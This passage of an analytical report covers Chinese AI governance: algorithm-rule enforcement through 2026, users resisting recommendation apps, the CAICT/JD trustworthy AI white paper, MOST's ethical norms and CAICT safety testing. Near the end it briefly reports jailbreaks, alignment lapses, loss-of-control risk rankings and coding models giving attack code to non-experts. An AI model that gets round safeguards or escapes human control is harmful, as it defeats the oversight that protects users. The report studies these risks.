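Creemers explained that the fines were so low because, since 1996, ministries had been unable to set fines above 30,000 yuan for business violations of their own rules, although laws and State Council regulations could set higher ones. He expected the limit to rise after a recent revision of the law on administrative punishments, and the final provisions did allow larger fines. Huld still considered 100,000 yuan, then under $16,000, insignificant for a large technology company. She expected vague wording to cause misunderstandings, small companies to struggle with the costs and regulators to impose fines inconsistently. However, she noted that the rules overlapped with other laws that carry much larger penalties, and that public shaming might work on big companies.

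Triolo was more confident, and read the draft as a signal that regulators would examine every corner of the digital economy and would not fall behind in regulating algorithms. He was too optimistic about the pace. In November 2024, around the end of the guiding opinion's three-year period, regulators still saw enough wrong with the platforms to start a special campaign. Lim (2024), in *Beijing's internet censors have a new target*, reported that the CAC gave companies three months to fix their algorithms, in particular those that trap people in "information cocoons" of content they already like. The campaign also covered price discrimination and required delivery platforms to disclose how they estimate times and plan routes, according to China Daily.

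More specific rules came only in January 2026, when the authorities issued a trial "negative list" of forbidden practices for services such as food delivery, ride-hailing and online travel. *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多“工具”* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described this as a move from general principles to concrete rules, which implies that the principles of 2022 had not been enough. The following month, the CAC called in representatives of 19 platforms, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026).

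TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reported that 14 platforms had made 63 changes and 139 commitments by May. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reported that platforms had promised not to vary prices by a customer's browsing history or willingness to pay, and to stop assigning orders by a worker's age or gender. They had also largely abolished fines for late deliveries. The CAC nevertheless complained of "selective rectification" and of companies that would not act until their competitors did. Its counts of changes and commitments do not show how many shoppers still pay more than other customers.

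Riders have seen more tangible signs of change. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) describes an app in Suzhou that now measures how long riders wait at red lights and adds that time to their deadlines. One rider told the state news agency that he no longer needed to run red lights. Meituan, a large delivery company, also logs riders off after 12 hours of deliveries. 姜 and 甘 interviewed a rider whom the system had forced offline more than 200 times for their report on the first year of such limits, *“防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (2026). He worked such long hours because he needed the money, and a limit on hours doesn't meet that need unless the pay per order rises.

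The heaviest penalty that Yicai mentions was imposed under antitrust law. In July 2026, the market regulator fined Trip.com 5.179 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position, more than 50,000 times the highest fine in the algorithm provisions. This supports Huld's point that the main risk to companies comes from outside those provisions. In September, Beijing's market regulator opened investigations into four other travel platforms, partly over opaque algorithms.

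New drafts would give some of the duties a stronger legal basis. In July, the CAC published a revision of the more general rules on internet services that would forbid companies to force "intelligent" services on users, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). In October, the labour ministry proposed rules that come much closer to what the rider needed in 2021. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026) reports that companies would have 48 hours to investigate and respond when a worker disputes pay, working hours or a ban. Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* (2026) adds that companies could no longer let an algorithm alone decide to ban a worker, and would have to explain the algorithm's basic principles to workers. Analysts in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) warned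 that financial pressures and enforcement problems could limit the effect of these rules too.

### Issue #157: users who resist

In September 2021, while the draft was open for comment, Ding's feature translation in ChinAI issue #157 was about people trying to escape recommendation algorithms on their own. The article, from the Chinese nonfiction platform Truman Story, followed several members of a group against "technology dependence" on Douban, a site where people review books and films and join discussion groups. The group had started in May and already had nearly 16,000 members. Chinese internet users spent an average of 5.1 hours a day on apps in the second quarter of that year. Ding left the text of the draft to DigiChina and recommended its expert forum under "Four to Forward".

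The founder, A' Bi, was a graduate student in Changsha. She started the group after a paper on the working conditions of food delivery workers under algorithms, a problem the draft covered in its article on workers, led her to think about her own life as a user. At first she had to hide her phone to concentrate on reading and crafts. Later she found that time passed slowly enough for her to feel "her own existence". Another member, though, deleted her social media apps and then became anxious about missing what everyone else was discussing. A' Bi thought that most people do not need to keep up with current events and are really afraid of being left behind by those around them.

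Xia Xi, a former big data analyst, drove about 100 kilometres a day around Shanghai to test autonomous cars. She worried that apps were listening to her conversations, and checked every app's permissions each time her phone updated. The article cites a video report that such recordings are of little use for advertising but very useful for voice recognition research. She also shared a shopping account with her partner and mother-in-law so that the platform could not tell who was buying what.

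Another member, Chen Zi, had felt that a flood of information was not making her world any bigger. She switched to RSS feeds, which deliver posts from sources she chose, and used social platforms only to look things up. She would find an event in Weibo's trending searches, read people's opinions on Douban, check WeChat for a clear explanation and write notes in her own format. Stan used only the web versions of Weibo and Douban because they were slow and clumsy enough to stop him from scrolling endlessly. Ding added that he had deleted Instagram the year before and hoped to copy Stan by checking Twitter only in a browser.

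These tactics show how useful the rights in the draft might be in daily life. Xia Xi used a shared account to make her profile less accurate. Article 15 would have let her edit the profile herself, but she would have had to trust the company not to keep what she deleted. Stan's problem was that scrolling was so easy, and it is unclear whether Article 8 would have required any company to slow its app down. Chen Zi avoided personalised feeds but still began with the trending list, one of the places where Article 11 required platforms to promote mainstream content. People in China who turn off personalisation may therefore see more of the content that platforms promote to everyone.

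The group also gives some reason to question Toner's doubt that many people would give up recommendations, since some members were willing to go to far more trouble than pressing a switch. But its 16,000 members were about one in 60,000 of China's internet users, and joining a group is easier than changing a habit. The people in the article had chosen to resist, and a writer had chosen them for their stories, so we cannot tell from them how common such worries were. There is also no evidence that Xia Xi's shared account confused the platform. Ding's summary does not quote the delivery workers who inspired the group, and they could not have used its methods, since a rider who deletes the app loses his job.

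## The trustworthy AI white paper and the ethical norms

In the same summer that the CAC drafted its rules on algorithms, two other Chinese documents, neither of them law, set out how people should develop and use AI in general. On 9 July 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research arm of the e-commerce company JD.com, published a white paper on trustworthy AI during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 25 September, an expert committee under MOST issued ethical norms for everyone who oversees, develops, supplies or uses AI.

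### The white paper's standards

CSET translated CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) into English on 25 August. The preface cites a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must guard against the risks of AI and keep it secure, reliable and controllable. Governments had already agreed on broad principles, such as those the G20 adopted in 2019. CAICT and JD wanted to turn these into methods that engineers could apply.

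The risks listed in the white paper include algorithms that are unsafe in use, opaque models and biased decisions that come from the data, as He (2021) reported from the conference in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*. In response, the white paper sets five standards. AI should be reliable and controllable, transparent and explainable, protective of data, clear about who is responsible, and diverse and inclusive.

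A program that looks for tumours in X-rays shows what these standards might mean in practice. It is reliable if slightly blurring a picture does not change its diagnosis, and explainable if a doctor can find out which part of the picture led to the diagnosis. The hospital must keep the pictures private, and someone must be responsible for a missed tumour. To be inclusive, the program must work equally well for kinds of patients who were rare in its training data.

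### Federated learning and differential privacy

CAICT and JD recommended wider use of two techniques, federated learning and differential privacy, to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks.

Federated learning allows several organisations to train one model without pooling their data. Suppose that two hospitals want to predict which patients will need intensive care, and that their model consists of a single number, the weight it gives to a patient's age. A server sends both hospitals the same starting value. The first hospital adjusts it to fit its 100 records and arrives at 0.4, while the second has 300 records and arrives at 0.8. They send only these two numbers back, and the server averages them in proportion to the number of records:

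(100 × 0.4 + 300 × 0.8) / 400 = 0.7.

The server then sends 0.7 to both hospitals for another round. Real models can have billions of weights, but the procedure is the same, and the records never leave the hospitals.

So an attacker who breaks into the server will find no patient records there, but may be able to recover some from the model itself. The American standards agency NIST warns that trained models can leak whole images and snippets of text from their training data. Federated learning therefore needs a second technique to limit what anyone can learn about individuals from the finished model, and the strongest one known is differential privacy.

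Partnership on AI's *Differentially Private Federated Statistics* quotes the computer scientists who describe its aim as "learning nothing about an individual while learning useful information about a population". It works by adding random noise. Suppose that a company wants to know how many of its 1,000 workers have had depression. Each worker tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. When a share p of the workers has had depression, the expected share of "yes" answers is

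p/2 + 1/4.

If 350 workers answer "yes", the company can estimate p as 2 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 20 percent. It learns little about any one of them, because a worker who has never had depression still answers "yes" a quarter of the time.

Formally, a method is differentially private if a change in one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. In the survey, a worker who has had depression answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who has not does so with probability 1/4. The factor is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Engineers can protect a model similarly by adding noise during training.

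Noise makes results less accurate, especially for small groups. The coin tosses alone typically shift the estimate by about 3 percentage points for 1,000 workers and about 12 points for 50. A company that protects privacy more strictly may therefore serve minorities worse, which puts two of the white paper's five standards in conflict. The techniques also do little for some other standards. A model trained with both techniques can still misread a manipulated picture, or learn the wrong thing from badly chosen rewards, as the wolf in ChinAI #148 did.

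### Its recommendations and their force

CAICT and JD also recommended commercial insurance for AI, more legislation on trustworthy AI, and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Insurance would be most useful where responsibility is hard to establish. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, its manufacturer, the developer of its vision software and the delivery company may blame each other for years, whereas an insurer could pay the pedestrian first and argue with the companies later. Insurers would also have a reason to charge less for systems that had passed a good test. However, they need records of past accidents to set prices, and these are scarce for a new technology.

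The advice on AGI came sixteen months before ChatGPT's release, when few policy documents anywhere discussed the subject. But its general call for caution gives laboratories little idea of which experiments to avoid.

CAICT is a think tank, so its white paper has no legal force. But the paper has influence because CAICT often represents the position of MIIT, as Matt Sheehan explained in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021). Companies could therefore read it as a hint of what the ministry might require later.

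CAICT had also launched its first "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" in April 2021, calling on Chinese companies to submit their systems for testing. Sheehan found this more promising than anything in the white paper. He thought benchmarks for explainability or robustness might both measure and drive progress, as the ImageNet contest had in image recognition, though he expected the first ones to be crude. Explainability will probably be harder to test than robustness. ImageNet's judges could check a program's label against the correct one, but there is often no agreed correct explanation of a decision.

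### The ethical norms

The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee wrote the ethical norms. CSET published a translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), and AGORA, a database of AI policies, carries another English version, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The committee's members came from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and private companies. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China, two of the seven were executives of JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. JD therefore probably contributed to both the white paper and the norms.

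Article 3 lists six principles: human well-being, fairness and justice, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and better knowledge of ethics. The committee then set 18 specific requirements for four kinds of activity.

| Activity | Articles | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Management (policy, standards, supervision) | 5–9 | Do not rush; define the limits of official power; monitor risks and give early warning |
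| Research and development | 10–13 | Refuse unethical projects; improve data quality; make systems easier to audit; avoid bias |
| Supply | 14–17 | Compete fairly; check quality; tell users that a product uses AI and let them opt out easily; plan for emergencies and compensation |
| Use | 18–22 | Assess a product before using it; avoid misuse; never endanger national security or public safety; report flaws |

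Under the fourth principle, people must be free to refuse an AI service, and to stop interacting with an AI system or halt its operation at any time. AI must always remain under "human control" in CSET's translation and under "meaningful human control" in AGORA's. The word "meaningful" would make the standard much more demanding, because a clerk who approves several hundred of an algorithm's decisions an hour has formal control but hardly meaningful control. The article also does not specify who may halt a system. A passenger should presumably be able to stop a driverless taxi, but the taxis would be useless if every passer-by could stop them.

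CSET notes in its introduction that the document provides for neither enforcement nor punishment. That is the main difference between the norms and a CAC rule. Article 16 of the norms requires companies to give users an easy way to stop using AI, and the algorithm provisions contain a similar duty to let users turn recommendations off. A company that ignores the CAC's version risks a small fine, while one that ignores the committee's version faces no penalty unless it has also broken a law. Sometimes it will have, since the norms repeat some existing legal duties, such as those on consent and monopolies. AGORA lists the norms as proposed and not yet enacted, although under Article 25 they took effect on the day of publication.

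The norms go further in one respect than the CAC's provisions, which do not cover the algorithms of government bodies. Under Article 7 of the norms, the people who make and enforce AI policy should not use their power to infringe anyone's rights. But a citizen cannot take an official to court for breaking this norm.

### Familiar principles and Chinese practice

Sheehan's main point was that the white paper's principles were not specifically Chinese. The five standards match a framework by the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and are close to the OECD's definition of trustworthy AI. CAICT and JD also reviewed dozens of foreign initiatives, from White House executive orders to projects at IBM. He concluded that foreign debates on privacy and surveillance reach Chinese policymakers even when direct criticism from Americans does not, though he thought this influence was unlikely to stop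 the worst abuses.

Before either document appeared, MERICS compared earlier Chinese principles with what the state and companies did. It found a large gap, which is not unique to China but is particularly pronounced there because the Party relies on AI for political control. The government uses AI for mass surveillance and the ethnic profiling of Uighurs. It is also a major customer of the companies that sign ethical pledges, so they have a financial reason to sell it tools that their principles seem to rule out. The Party's leaders see no contradiction, because they rank stability and national security above individual privacy. MERICS warns that Chinese officials who write "human rights" into AI principles are not endorsing liberal democratic values.

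The two accounts are largely compatible, since Sheehan compared texts with each other while MERICS compared them with practice. A match with Deloitte's framework mostly shows how general such frameworks are. A facial recognition system for finding Uighurs in a crowd could score well on reliability, explainability and data protection, but testing those qualities would not show whether the police should have it. The MERICS evidence is therefore more informative about how China governs AI. MERICS did report some signs of change, mostly as a result of public pressure. For example, a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its face scans at the entrance and won.

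A search found no 2021 ChinAI issue that translated, linked to or discussed the white paper or the norms. English-speaking readers got access to the white paper through CSET, whose *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers* also lists later papers by CAICT.

### CAICT's later reports and loss of control

ChinAI did cover CAICT's later work on safety. In January 2026, Ding's readers voted for him to translate slides by four authors from CAICT, an industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. He published the first half in issue #343, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The report supports Sheehan's point about foreign influence, since it cites a German study of "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and Stanford's AI Index. It lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. It also reports that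 all fifteen models in a CAICT test made things up more than 10 percent of the time.

CAICT ranked the risk of losing control of AI in a safety report of 24 November 2025. Ding covered the report two months after the slides, in ChinAI issue #351, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, CAICT ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over AGI would be extremely severe, but it is only a "medium-low priority" because it is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

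A simple scoring system that gives each factor 1 to 3 points and adds them up illustrates how this can happen. Loss of control gets 3 for severity and 1 each for likelihood and maturity, a total of 5, while the chatbot leaks get 1, 3 and 3, a total of 7. Such a method counts much the same doubt twice, because an immature technology is unlikely to do harm soon. If CAICT instead multiplied the size of a harm by its probability, a small chance of a catastrophe could rank first.

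Other Chinese experts were more worried. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that a new roadmap for AI standards reflects growing concern about loss of control. Zeng Yi, a member of the committee behind the ethical norms, co-led a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference that mentions risks to "even human survival" and proposes international procedures for halting dangerous experiments. The legal scholar Zhou Hui wants a law that lets the central government suspend the development of high-risk AI. In 2023 the State Council announced plans for a general AI law, but later legislative plans were vaguer, so the legislation CAICT and JD had asked for was still incomplete at the end of 2025.

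CAICT's testing has become much more substantial since 2021. In July 2025 it assessed 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable". In one set of tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. Ding had earlier written that CAICT's safety benchmark was narrowing to cover little more than made-up answers, but he corrected himself in #351 because he had missed these tests. He also noted that CAICT had anonymised most of its results, which makes them much less useful to a customer choosing between models. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register and promised to publish results.

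The later reports also show a difference in safety testing that a comparison of principles in 2021 could not have shown. According to CAICT, foreign tests tend to emphasise advanced risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values.

### From ethical norms to ethics reviews

The ethical norms slowly led to more concrete procedures. The CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* set the direction in 2022, and trial measures on ethics reviews for science and technology followed in 2023. On 3 April 2026, MIIT and nine other agencies issued trial measures specifically for AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. MOST had been responsible for the norms, but MIIT took the lead on the reviews.

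*Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) describes reviews that centre on six aspects. Four of these are also principles in the 2021 norms: human well-being, fairness and justice, controllability and trustworthiness, and privacy. Reviewers are to examine whether an algorithm's design is reasonable, what its developers disclose and how they protect private data. The agencies also promised technical standards, training and better tools, since many companies lack the means to carry out a review. An August 2025 draft covered AI research and development in China that might endanger health, human dignity, the environment or public order. It provided for follow-up reviews every 6 or 12 months and emergency reviews within 72 hours, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*.

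A duty to put a project before a review committee is more definite than the duty to "strengthen self-discipline" in Article 10 of the norms. But under the system China set up in 2023, institutions are the first to review their own work, and a company's committee may hesitate to stop a profitable product. When MERICS looked into the matter in 2021, Megvii was one of the few Chinese companies that already had an AI ethics committee, but one of the foreign experts it listed as a member said he had never joined.
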